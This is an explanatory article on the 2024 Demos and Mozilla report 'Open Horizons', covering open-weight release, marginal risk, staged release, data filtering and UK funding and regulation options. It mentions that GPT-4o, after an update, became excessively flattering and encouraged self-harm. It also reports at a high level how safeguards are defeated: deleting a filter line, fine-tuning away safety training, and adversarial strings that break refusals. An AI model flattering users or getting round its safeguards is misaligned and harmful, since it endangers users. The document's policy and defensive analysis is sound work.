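# "Open Horizons": the 2024 Demos report on options between open and closed AI

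## What the report is and the dispute it addressed

*Open Horizons* is a 2024 report about how openly developers should share artificial intelligence (AI) models and what the UK government could fund or regulate in response. Demos, a British think tank, and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, published it. Programmers have shared source code for decades, and this open-source software now runs alongside commercial products and often inside them. As AI models became more capable, many people argued that some were too dangerous to offer for public download. Others answered that secrecy was also dangerous because it would leave a few companies in control of a technology that nobody else could examine.

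Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at Demos, led the work. She had earlier run projects on open-source model sharing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, according to Tech Policy Press' *Elizabeth Seger*. The report came out between June and December 2024. It drew on an expert workshop held in June, and in December *State of Open* (2024), a review by OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, called it recent. Mozilla, a partner on the report, favoured openness in AI. Its *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) described a two-year effort to "promote and defend" that openness. Mozilla also supported Demos's follow-up report, *The Open Dividend*, which argues for a British openness strategy, according to Mozilla's *Open by Design* (2025).

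This account of *Open Horizons* relies on summaries. It takes the report's aim from the abstract in the catalogue of APO, a policy research library, and the policy options from OpenUK. Details of the workshop and the technical proposals come from a post, also titled *Open Horizons*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

Dave Buckley of OpenMined took part in the June workshop, and OpenMined says its own methods feature prominently in the resulting report. That is normal for an expert workshop. Such a meeting can collect technical options that no single researcher would know about and reveal agreement between people who usually argue. It cannot show how common a view is outside the room, because the organisers choose who attends. A day of discussion also does not measure how dangerous a model is or how well a safeguard holds. Informed people thought the workshop's proposals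 were worth pursuing, but that is weaker than evidence that they work.

### Open source, open weights and closed models

For software, "open source" has a fixed definition, which dates from 1998 and has ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works and no discrimination between users or fields of use (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023). An AI model has more parts than a program does. Its architecture is the code that lays out its structure. Its weights are the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, and training code adjusts them step by step until the model performs well. Inference code runs the finished model. A developer can publish any of these parts, or the training data, and keep the rest private.

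Open-source AI, in the strict sense, is released under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all.

Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, shows why the first two need separate names. Meta called it open source, but its licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other large language models on its outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, criticised the label as misleading. By the definitions above, Llama 2 is an open-weight model. Seger and colleagues nevertheless used "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights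 are public at no cost, reasoning that a licence will not deter someone planning serious harm. Their argument about "open-sourcing" is therefore about open weights.

Publishing a model's weights differs from publishing source code, which a programmer can read to work out why a program behaves as it does. Weights can't be read this way. In a comment printed by the Linux Foundation (2025), Michael Yuan, founder of the developer organisation GOSIM, compares them to compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights are easier to change than binaries, though, because anyone with the weights and some computing power can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, without seeing the original data.

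This leaves it unclear what the "source" of a model is. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, ask whether it is the training data or the weights, since people modify a model through its weights. They add that a developer who finds fraudulent material in the data has no simple way to remove it from the finished model without retraining.

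Safeguards are the more contentious difference. Seger and colleagues point out that users could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of inference code, because the filter was separate from the model. Fine-tuning can undo protections built into the model itself. People can also use released weights to attack other models. Researchers used two open-weight models to generate strings of characters that defeat a model's refusals, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

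Publishing a model's weights differs from publishing software in how much expensive work people get from a download. Developers cannot recall published weights or published software, or make anyone install a corrected version. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, which few organisations could pay. Most people therefore had little use for training code without weights, while the weights gave them the finished product. This made the dispute more about weights than about any other part of a model.

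### Openness as a matter of degree

Mozilla had a working account of openness before the June workshop. On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 40 people from AI start-ups, non-profit laboratories and civil society. Mozilla's *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI* presented a technical and a policy memorandum, and the full proceedings, by Basdevant and colleagues, followed in May.

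The participants treated openness as a set of separate choices. One is access to artefacts, meaning the datasets, code and weights, each with its own subdivisions. Many open-weight developers publish far less than the Allen Institute for AI did with OLMo, a pair of small language models. The institute released the full datasets, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

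Distribution concerns who gets the artefacts and when. A developer may let anyone download a model immediately, restrict downloads to people it has identified, or start with auditors and give others access later. Licensing determines what recipients may do with the artefacts. Different artefacts can have different licences, since a licence written for code may not suit a file of numbers.

Transparency about safeguards includes disclosing filters, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Tiwari (2024), in *Policy Readout*, explains that this disclosure lets outsiders test whether the protections work, but also gives people who want to get around them something to study.

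The proceedings sort earlier attempts to define openness into gradients, scores and binary tests. The best-known gradient, by the researcher Irene Solaiman, has six levels, from fully closed through staged and hosted access to fully open. One drawback of scores is that two models can reach the same total for unrelated reasons. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, also criticised one scoring index for encouraging people to treat transparency as a goal in itself rather than a means to ends such as accountability.

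Basdevant and colleagues chose not to set a minimum that a model must meet to count as open. Their framework describes a release and leaves readers to judge its merits. They do take a position on safety, arguing that it depends on the whole system around a model, including its interface, its filters and the setting in which people use it. This argument is persuasive for a company building a product, which can add filters to an open-weight model and monitor its users. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because a person who downloads the weights builds the system and can leave out the safeguards.

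### How the dispute had moved by 2024

Governments and companies met for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, amid a dispute over open and closed AI models. OpenUK (2023) wrote that week that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had built large proprietary models, leaned towards closed ones, while Meta, Stability AI and EleutherAI were developing open ones. Open source was not on the summit's agenda, though OpenUK later reported that French and Chinese representatives were believed to have raised it.

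Both sides of the dispute had commercial interests. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, noted that OpenAI and then the French company Mistral had moved away from openness, and that critics wondered how much the companies were acting for safety and how much to protect their market value.

Seger and colleagues made one of the fullest cases for caution in a 2023 paper. They wrote about "highly capable" foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They argued that such models might help malicious users build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people look for flaws and a fix is usually simple. Seger and colleagues expected publishing these models to help attackers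 more, because attackers could remove safeguards and add abilities by fine-tuning, while defenders would need much time to find flaws and would often have no simple fix.

The paper's other main argument was that developers could provide much of what people want from open source by other means. Seger and colleagues grouped the benefits into outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI, and looked for other ways to achieve each. They proposed structured access, which lets chosen researchers and auditors examine a model under set conditions without receiving a copy, and staged release, which widens access in steps. They also wanted secure research collaborations and more public involvement in decisions about AI. They conceded that these alternatives had shortcomings. One is that under structured access the company usually decides who may examine its model.

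They wrote that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. They concluded only that some future models should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially", and should stay closed until society had better defences. They judged it prudent to assume that the next generation might be dangerous enough to keep closed, partly because of a warning from Anthropic, which knew its own models well but also sold access to closed ones. After tests with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had warned that effects that were probably small at the time could become serious within two or three years.

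Mozilla worried instead about closed systems, which it argued are hard to evaluate and trust, and shut out developers who would otherwise build their own applications. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, made the case for openness in the article *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (2024). The Columbia proceedings cite Seger and colleagues as an example of the view that governments should restrict access to open models to tackle the risks of AI, which the proceedings give as disinformation and non-consensual intimate images. This blurs the disagreement somewhat, because although the 2023 paper discussed disinformation, its case for withholding models depended mainly on far larger harms from models that did not yet exist.

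How convincing that case is depends on how much proof a developer should need before withholding a model. In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and in many cases found the evidence lacking, as Basdevant and colleagues report. Supporters of openness saw this as a reason not to restrict models based on forecasts of harm. Those who favored caution could reply that a lack of evidence offers little reassurance when nobody can reverse a release, and that studies of existing models reveal little about more capable ones.

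Both sides could at least agree to measure marginal risk. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* called the comparison a promising way to make the discussion more rigorous. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, supported open-weight models in 2024 while urging the government to watch for risks. That July the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a joint statement by specialists with differing views, including Seger. The signatories concluded that the conflict between the two sides was receding and had left real common ground, and they set out the unanswered questions about governing these models.

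### What the report set out to do

The abstract of *Open Horizons* describes a debate that began as an "us-v.-them standoff" and turned into collaboration. It says the report covers emerging consensus, remaining disagreement and open questions, and "does not pit risks against benefits". The report's stated aims are to examine what kinds of evidence people should collect when deciding whether to release a model, and to find ways of reducing any risks of openness. Its technical material includes protected hardware through which outsiders can examine a closed model, and it suggests options for investment and regulation to the UK government.

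This framing let Seger and Mozilla work on the same document. A person who expects the next generation of models to be dangerous and a person who doubts it can both want better tests and stronger safeguards without settling that disagreement. The framing also avoids treating openness as a single quantity to trade off against safety, since a developer can publish its test results and training data while withholding its weights. But better evidence will sometimes show that a release carries a serious risk that no available safeguard removes, and somebody then has to weigh that risk against what the public would gain from the model. For extreme risks, Seger and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that developers withhold the weights for the time being.

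## Deciding how openly to release a model

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to find out what harm the model could help someone do, and how much of that help people can already get elsewhere. The developer can then choose which parts to release and to whom, add safeguards, and test those safeguards while it can still hold the weights back.

*Open Horizons* has material on most of these steps. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, date the report to August 2024. They say its techniques include filtering training data, training models to resist tampering, testing models after tampering, staged release, and tracing models after publication, as well as ordinary safety tests, customer checks and incident reporting. Seger co-wrote both the report and this survey, so the list is probably accurate.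 The marginal-risk test comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues.

### Measuring what a model can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI explains its methods in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Seventy short tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the hardest require ten or more years' experience. In longer tests, a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

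The results could overstate or understate the risk. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well might still fail against a well-guarded company. But a determined attacker would make a special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, which AISI did not. A small developer may be unable to run tests on this scale. According to OpenUK, the report suggests that AISI support start-ups and open-source groups with resources and safety standards.

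### Marginal risk

A high score is not enough to show that publishing the weights is dangerous, because the marginal risk may still be small. If a public textbook explains a hazardous procedure as well as the model does, the release adds little risk.

The US telecommunications administration (NTIA) made this comparison for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Public Safety*. It concluded that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help than sources already on the internet, though future models might. That finding soon became outdated. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain such weapons.

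The answer also depends on what counts as already available. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 therefore added little to what people could already do with closed models, but it let them do it unsupervised. Anthropic can monitor how people use its models and ban those who misuse them, while anyone with suitable hardware can run GLM-5.2 in private. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use, with a full run on a simulated network costing an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for either version of Opus.

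AISI treats the delay between closed and open models as time for defenders to strengthen their systems using the best closed models. The delay was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months by mid-2026. The newer figure is based on two open-weight models and covers only hacking. AISI also cautions that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

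Marginal risk is a less useful measure when every developer applies it separately. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if none looked risky on its own. Two companies with similar models can each cite the other's as evidence that releasing their own adds little risk. The comparison still makes sense for a single developer, because the developer cannot take a rival's model off the internet. But a government that wants to know how much risk has grown over a year needs a fixed baseline.

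### Options between closed and open

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on a scale of how much access outsiders had. The table lists five levels of that scale and the main weakness of each.

| Level | What outsiders can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | Nobody outside can check the developer's claims |
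| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app and read the replies | Researchers can test only the surface, while misuse remains possible |
| API (a connection for other software) | Run many tests, and sometimes fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | The developer decides who gets access and can withdraw it |
| Downloadable | Run, study and change the model privately | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer cannot track them |
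| Fully open | Also examine the training data and repeat the training | Malicious users can also learn how to build harmful models |

Solaiman also counts staged release as a level, though in practice it moves a model through several of the others. In 2019 OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Staged release therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. Restricting downloads to approved researchers has a similar weakness, because the researchers can pass the files on.

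The developer also has to learn something from the stages. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer offering fine-tuning through its own service as one stage would usually let people choose their training data, so that it can observe realistic misuse before releasing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes release tiers that depend on a risk assessment.

*Open Horizons* adds ways to share part of what a model offers. One uses a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs a computation while hiding the model or data inside it. A developer loads the weights and an outside researcher loads tests. The hardware runs the tests and returns only the results both sides agreed to share, so the researcher learns how the model behaves without getting a copy. According to OpenMined's post on the report, this gives structured access to a closed model while protecting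 the developer's intellectual property.

An enclave suits a researcher with a specific question, but it doesn't help a company that wants to build a product on a model without depending on the developer. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware, and the developer has to agree to the tests, which it usually has no obligation to do.

Other technical compromises are further from use. A developer can place part of a model on the user's machine and keep the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down, because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer can also publish an encrypted model that users can run without decrypting it. Leading open-weight models now have trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that this method is practical only for models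 with tens of millions.

The report also discusses retrieval, in which a model searches a separate store of documents before answering. A developer could publish a general model and keep documents on sensitive biology, for example, in a store that only approved laboratories may use. People would get most of the model's benefits, and the developer could still close the store or change who has access.

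For this to work, the published weights must lack the sensitive knowledge, and outsiders must be unable to find it elsewhere. The second condition is harder to meet. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without certain biological knowledge could still use it when given the relevant text. Retrieval is therefore better suited to secret material, such as unpublished laboratory data, than to material scattered across public papers. Nobody has directly tested how much worse a model without the knowledge performs on complex real-world tasks when it can search for what it needs. Human experts search their own subject better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models.

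Outside audits can show whether a closed system behaves as its owner claims. "Open Horizons" cites an OpenMined project with the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which studies the effects of recommendation algorithms. The project used OpenMined's PySyft software to let outsiders audit the working recommender systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The report also argues for wider programmes of researcher access and points to a programme OpenMined is developing with Reddit that aims to protect users' privacy.

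These projects are evidence that a company can open a live commercial system to inspection without handing over its data. But auditing a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos people see, is different from testing whether a general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack. An auditor looking for dangerous skills needs to modify the model as well as question it, because an attacker with the weights would modify it. Auditors could do this in an enclave if the developer let them fine-tune the model there.

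### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Users of an open-weight model can remove its filters and undo its safety training. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that the training can be undone within minutes. AISI's researchers rated data filtering among the most important techniques for reducing the risk of a release. They called their ratings best guesses, and AISI had helped run the main study supporting the technique.

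That study, by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, tested the idea that safety training tends to hide knowledge a model already has, so an attacker only needs to recover it. If the model never learned the material, the attacker must teach it from scratch.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program first searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious vocabulary and let through the roughly 91% that contained too few to be flagged. In one version of the filter, the researchers discarded the rest. In another, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much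 computing power as the training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions than the unfiltered one but did as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Post-training safeguards had lasted less than a tenth as long.

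The tenfold figure measures how much retraining a model withstands, so it does not mean that an attack is ten times less likely. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study, note that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be the greater obstacle, but researchers don't yet know how much it would slow an attacker. The models tested were also small, and a larger one might learn the same facts from fewer stray documents.

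Filtering alone failed when an attacker supplied the missing knowledge with the question. Another defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this attack, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplied text with fine-tuning.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite in their survey a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in which filtering was ineffective. They conclude from this and other work that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little about narrow topics or general habits such as rudeness. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

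### Checking before publication

A developer's last chance to catch a mistake in an open model comes before it publishes the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it had become excessively flattering and had encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer that regrets publishing weights can stop offering them, which slows their spread, or release a safer model in the hope that people switch, but existing copies will keep working.

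This is why the final check has to cover what a model could do after someone has changed it. The developer, or an auditor with full access, fine-tunes a copy to bring out the dangerous skill, then repeats the original tests. In their survey, Casper and colleagues credit *Open Horizons* with covering such tests, but developers have been slow to adopt them. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from hostile fine-tuning done before release.

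The testing methods are also immature. People can alter a model in various ways, such as merging it with another or deleting some of its weights, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of change may fail against another. Testing every combination would be too expensive. A good result therefore shows that the testers' attacks failed, which is useful evidence but doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail. Because a developer cannot recall the weights after release, it has reason to wait and test further when the results are unclear and the possible harm is severe.

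### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, describes how the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models could do.

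On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of the model without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering removed 9.5 points of the 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from the model's general improvement at programming, since understanding code better also helps a model find flaws in it.

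A judgement based on marginal risk depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro is a large step up from K3, solving well over twice as many tasks. But V4.1-Flash, an open model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had already scored 85.7% on the same test. Compared with that model, publishing K3.1 Pro added no hacking ability that the overall score can detect. The unfiltered version would have beaten V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points. The filter's effect was small relative to the total gain over K3, but it was enough to keep K3.1 Pro below the best score an open model had already reached.

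That is a reasonable case for publishing, but it has gaps. Two models with similar total scores can fail on different tasks, and an attacker can use both. The comparison also needs to hold after tampering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. If Moonshot filtered only the added training, the model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and the resistance to tampering that O'Brien and colleagues found in models trained from scratch may not carry over. If fine-tuning restored the missing 9.5 points, K3.1 Pro would overtake V4.1-Flash, though fine-tuning might improve that model too. A fair test would be to fine-tune both and compare them task by task.

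Moonshot allowed at most 12 days between first public access and the release of the weights, which left little time to study the model's social effects. Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes several weeks or more. Testing before the launch could have made up for this. The weights are now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Few people own machines that can run a model this large, which limits casual misuse but not misuse by a well-funded group. The next developer to publish an open-weight model can include K3.1 Pro in its baseline.

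## Deciding what a government should fund and regulate

A developer decides about one model at a time, but a government can change what every developer can afford and legally do. *Open Horizons* lists ways the UK government could do this. OpenUK describes the list as non-exhaustive and divides it into five investments and five regulatory options. Its summary gives each option a line or two, without the reasoning, so the case for and against them has to come from other evidence.

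### What to fund

Companies can use open-source tools without paying the people who maintain them, which leaves much of that work underfunded. Financial backing for open-source ecosystems would help. The Royal Statistical Society made a similar proposal in June 2024, before *Open Horizons* appeared. Its *Post-election briefing* asked for £250 million over one parliament to cover an open-source unit in government, a fund for businesses, and new software.

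A government cannot keep the benefits of open AI at home. In OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), chief executive Amanda Brock points out that anyone may use open-source work for any lawful purpose, so a country that publishes its innovations also equips its competitors. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) add that hostile states can use open models to save years of work and billions of dollars.

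Public infrastructure is for people who have ideas but cannot pay for chips or data. In the report, it includes national foundation models, public computing power and open data libraries. A national model is the riskiest of these, because better models may appear soon after its launch. Brock argues that Britain would gain little from paying for new large models and should concentrate on AI agents, developer tools and adapting existing models. She cites the popularity of British projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which shows where British programmers are strong but not whether the country would need its own model if foreign suppliers cut it off. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* similarly argues for a national open-source laboratory, on the grounds that investing in open-source skills would bring better returns than trying to own the most advanced models.

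Copyright makes it even harder to train a model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, explains in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that developers in the UK may train only on material they own or have licensed. Public computing power is a safer purchase because researchers can use it with whichever model is best at the time. However, it achieves little if the government divides it among too many projects.

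Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a model, how they would do it and what would stop them. Small developers cannot afford much of this work, and because everyone benefits from the results, no single company has a strong reason to pay for it. Public funding for threat modelling and risk mitigation would fill the gap. But a detailed account of an attack also helps attackers, so officials would have to keep some findings secret, and the public could not check the reasons for restrictions based on them. The findings also go out of date, as the NTIA's 2024 conclusion about weapons did.

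A government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know what the economic effects would be. *Open Horizons* suggests researching the effects of both opening and restricting models. Much of the existing research comes from organisations with a stake in the answer. Mozilla, for example, cites a McKinsey survey that it supported, covering more than 700 businesses. Organisations that saw AI as vital to their competitive advantage were over 40% more likely than others to use open-source models and tools. Ambitious companies with skilled engineers may use more tools of every kind, so this doesn't show that open source gave them an advantage. Surveys of users also leave out the harm that misuse does to other people, so a study that counts only savings will favour openness.

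The last investment is a system of rewards for breakthroughs in AI safety and in uses that benefit society. Companies may underinvest in both because they cannot charge for all the good they do. With a prize, the government pays only for success, but the judges need a way to recognise it. If they reward a safeguard for withstanding a published list of attacks, researchers will build safeguards against that list, and real attackers will use other methods.

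### What to regulate

Customers and researchers often have to take a closed-model developer's word for how its model behaves. *Open Horizons* proposes transparency standards that would require developers of proprietary models to disclose critical information about safety and function. The audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion went ahead because the companies agreed to them, but a legal duty would also apply to companies that refuse. A developer might still comply by providing vague or selective documents, and disclosing certain details, such as how a filter works, would help people evade the filter. A duty that covers only proprietary models would also miss companies that publish their weights but keep their test results and training data secret. Outsiders cannot work out either from the weights.

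Liability can also be hard to assign when several organizations are involved. Suppose one company publishes a model's weights, another fine-tunes the model for medical advice, and a hospital uses it and harms a patient. Each can blame the others, and the patient may struggle to prove who was at fault. According to OpenUK, *Open Horizons* warns that unclear liability rules and safety standards could hold back innovation and make technology less safe. It proposes liability legislation that includes standards for openness.

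A liability rule can be clear and still be bad. Few companies would publish weights if the first developer were liable for everything anyone did with its model, but a developer that was never liable would have less reason to test its models. A sensible compromise would hold each company responsible for the dangers it could have found and prevented. Courts would then have to decide whether a developer should have expected someone to remove a safeguard when doing so takes only minutes.

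The government could also give AISI a defined role in helping start-ups and open-source groups with safety standards and resources. AISI released Inspect, its software for testing models, as open source in May 2024, so anyone can use and adapt it. BetaNews' *A practical solution to the AI challenge* describes this as a chance for the UK to set the standard for testing. A five-person company would need more than software to work out which dangers to test for and what a worrying result means, so AISI's staff would have to help too. They have limited time, and a start-up might advertise their help as official approval. If the same staff later had to judge the model, they would be assessing work they had helped to prepare.

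Open government data would help developers who cannot buy large private datasets. One option in the report is to make more data available and support democratic decisions about AI. The main danger is to privacy, because people can sometimes identify individuals by combining datasets that look anonymous, and a government cannot recall data after publishing it, just as a developer cannot recall released weights. The public may also object if large companies profit from health or school records without paying for them.

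### Who would qualify for an exemption

Regulation could require much the same paperwork from a volunteer who publishes a small model for free as from a company with a legal department. *Open Horizons* therefore suggests regulatory relief for models that meet set criteria for openness and transparency. Which models benefit would depend on those criteria. Meta called Llama 2 open source, for example, but its licence restricts some uses.

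Meta published Llama 2's weights but not its training data. The licence's limit of 700 million monthly users applied to companies already above it when Meta released the model, so it affected only a few very large rivals. Meta also prohibited everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other language models or for certain purposes, including military ones. Whether Llama 2 counts as open therefore depends on the rule a government chooses.

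| What the exemption requires | Does Llama 2 qualify? | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that the public can download | Yes | A developer can hide its data and test results and still get relief |
| A licence that allows any use | No | A dangerous model qualifies if its licence is generous enough |
| An open licence and published training data | No | Few developers can publish data that contains private or copyrighted material |
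| Good results in safety tests | It depends on the tests | Small developers must pay for testing, which is the kind of burden the exemption was meant to remove |

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses a version of the licence rule. Developers of general-purpose models don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on a model if its licence lets people obtain, use, change and distribute it, and if they publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenUK notes that developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model or for support, although posting a model on an open repository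 does not count as making money from it.

A model released on Llama 2's terms would not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption because of its licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, limits based on the number of users disqualify a model. A model of Llama 2's size would still fall below the EU's threshold for training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

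If Meta had dropped the restrictions, the same model could have qualified without being any safer. Any exemption that depends on licensing has this serious weakness. The EU limits the damage by exempting qualifying models from only some duties and by excluding the most powerful models. Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can estimate it without first running every safety test. *Beyond the Binary* favours tiers based on demonstrated safety, which would measure danger more directly but cost developers more.

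Companies also have a reason to use the word "open" loosely when that eases their legal obligations. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared more than 40 language models on 14 aspects of openness and warned that developers could abuse the EU exemption by calling partly open models open source. One of them, Andreas Liesenfeld, complained in Lawton (2024), *OpenUK*, that the EU had exempted open source without clearly defining it.

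The Open Source Initiative tried to settle the question in October 2024 with an Open Source AI Definition. Critics objected that it required too little data disclosure, and by July 2026 OpenUK judged that it had failed to win support. A British law could avoid the label by stating separately what a developer must publish and what it must let others do. *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) calls these "materials" and "permissions", and adds a third question about who develops and maintains the model.

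### What the UK has done since

The UK has since adopted measures that resemble several of the investments *Open Horizons* proposed, but it has made much less progress on regulation. The report may not have led to these measures. The Royal Statistical Society had asked for open-source funding before the report came out, and the Labour Party had promised a National Data Library in its 2024 election manifesto.

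The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which ministers presented to Parliament in January 2025. He recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power, at least twentyfold by 2030, so that researchers could train several models a year. He also wanted programme directors to be free to give large amounts of this computing power to a few important projects, because dividing it among many would have little effect.

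For the National Data Library, Clifford proposed that the government quickly choose at least five valuable public datasets to offer to researchers and companies. Officials would weigh privacy, national security and public trust, and could use artificial data in place of sensitive records. These proposals are close to the Demos options on computing power and data. But Clifford also wanted a copyright-cleared collection of British media that the country could license abroad, which would mean selling access to data rather than opening it.

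The government's open-source projects have been small. In July 2025 it announced a $1 million fellowship, starting in January 2026, for engineers to build open-source AI tools for public services. Werner (2025), in *UK Launches $1M AI Fellowship to Build Open-Source Tools for Public Services*, reports that Meta paid for it through a grant to the Alan Turing Institute and the fellows would use models such as Meta's Llama. The public may get useful software, but Meta also gains if civil servants get used to its models.

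In June 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced more support for open-source AI, described in the government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026). An Open-Source AI Builder Fund gives the best projects from a government hackathon 160,000 hours of processor time, worth over £500,000. The winners also get mentoring from the government's AI team. One winning tool finds patients who have been overlooked on hospital waiting lists and drafts letters to them. Narayan also set up and chairs a developer board of ten people under 30 to advise the government at meetings in 2026.

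That month the government's Sovereign AI fund, which invests in British companies, reported that start-ups had sent in over 200 applications in three months, asking for more than 67 million processor hours (*We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). The average application was for roughly 335,000 hours, about twice the whole open-source fund. That fund can help people turn prototypes into public services, but it is far too small to support a leading open model.

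Funding for testing and security has increased. The November 2026 Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Some of this fits the Demos option on threat modelling and risk mitigation, but the £500 million isn't broken down, so it is unclear how much will go to testing models. Burnham also offered AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluations while pressing the heads of the largest laboratories about the risks, whereas the Demos option was for start-ups and open-source groups.

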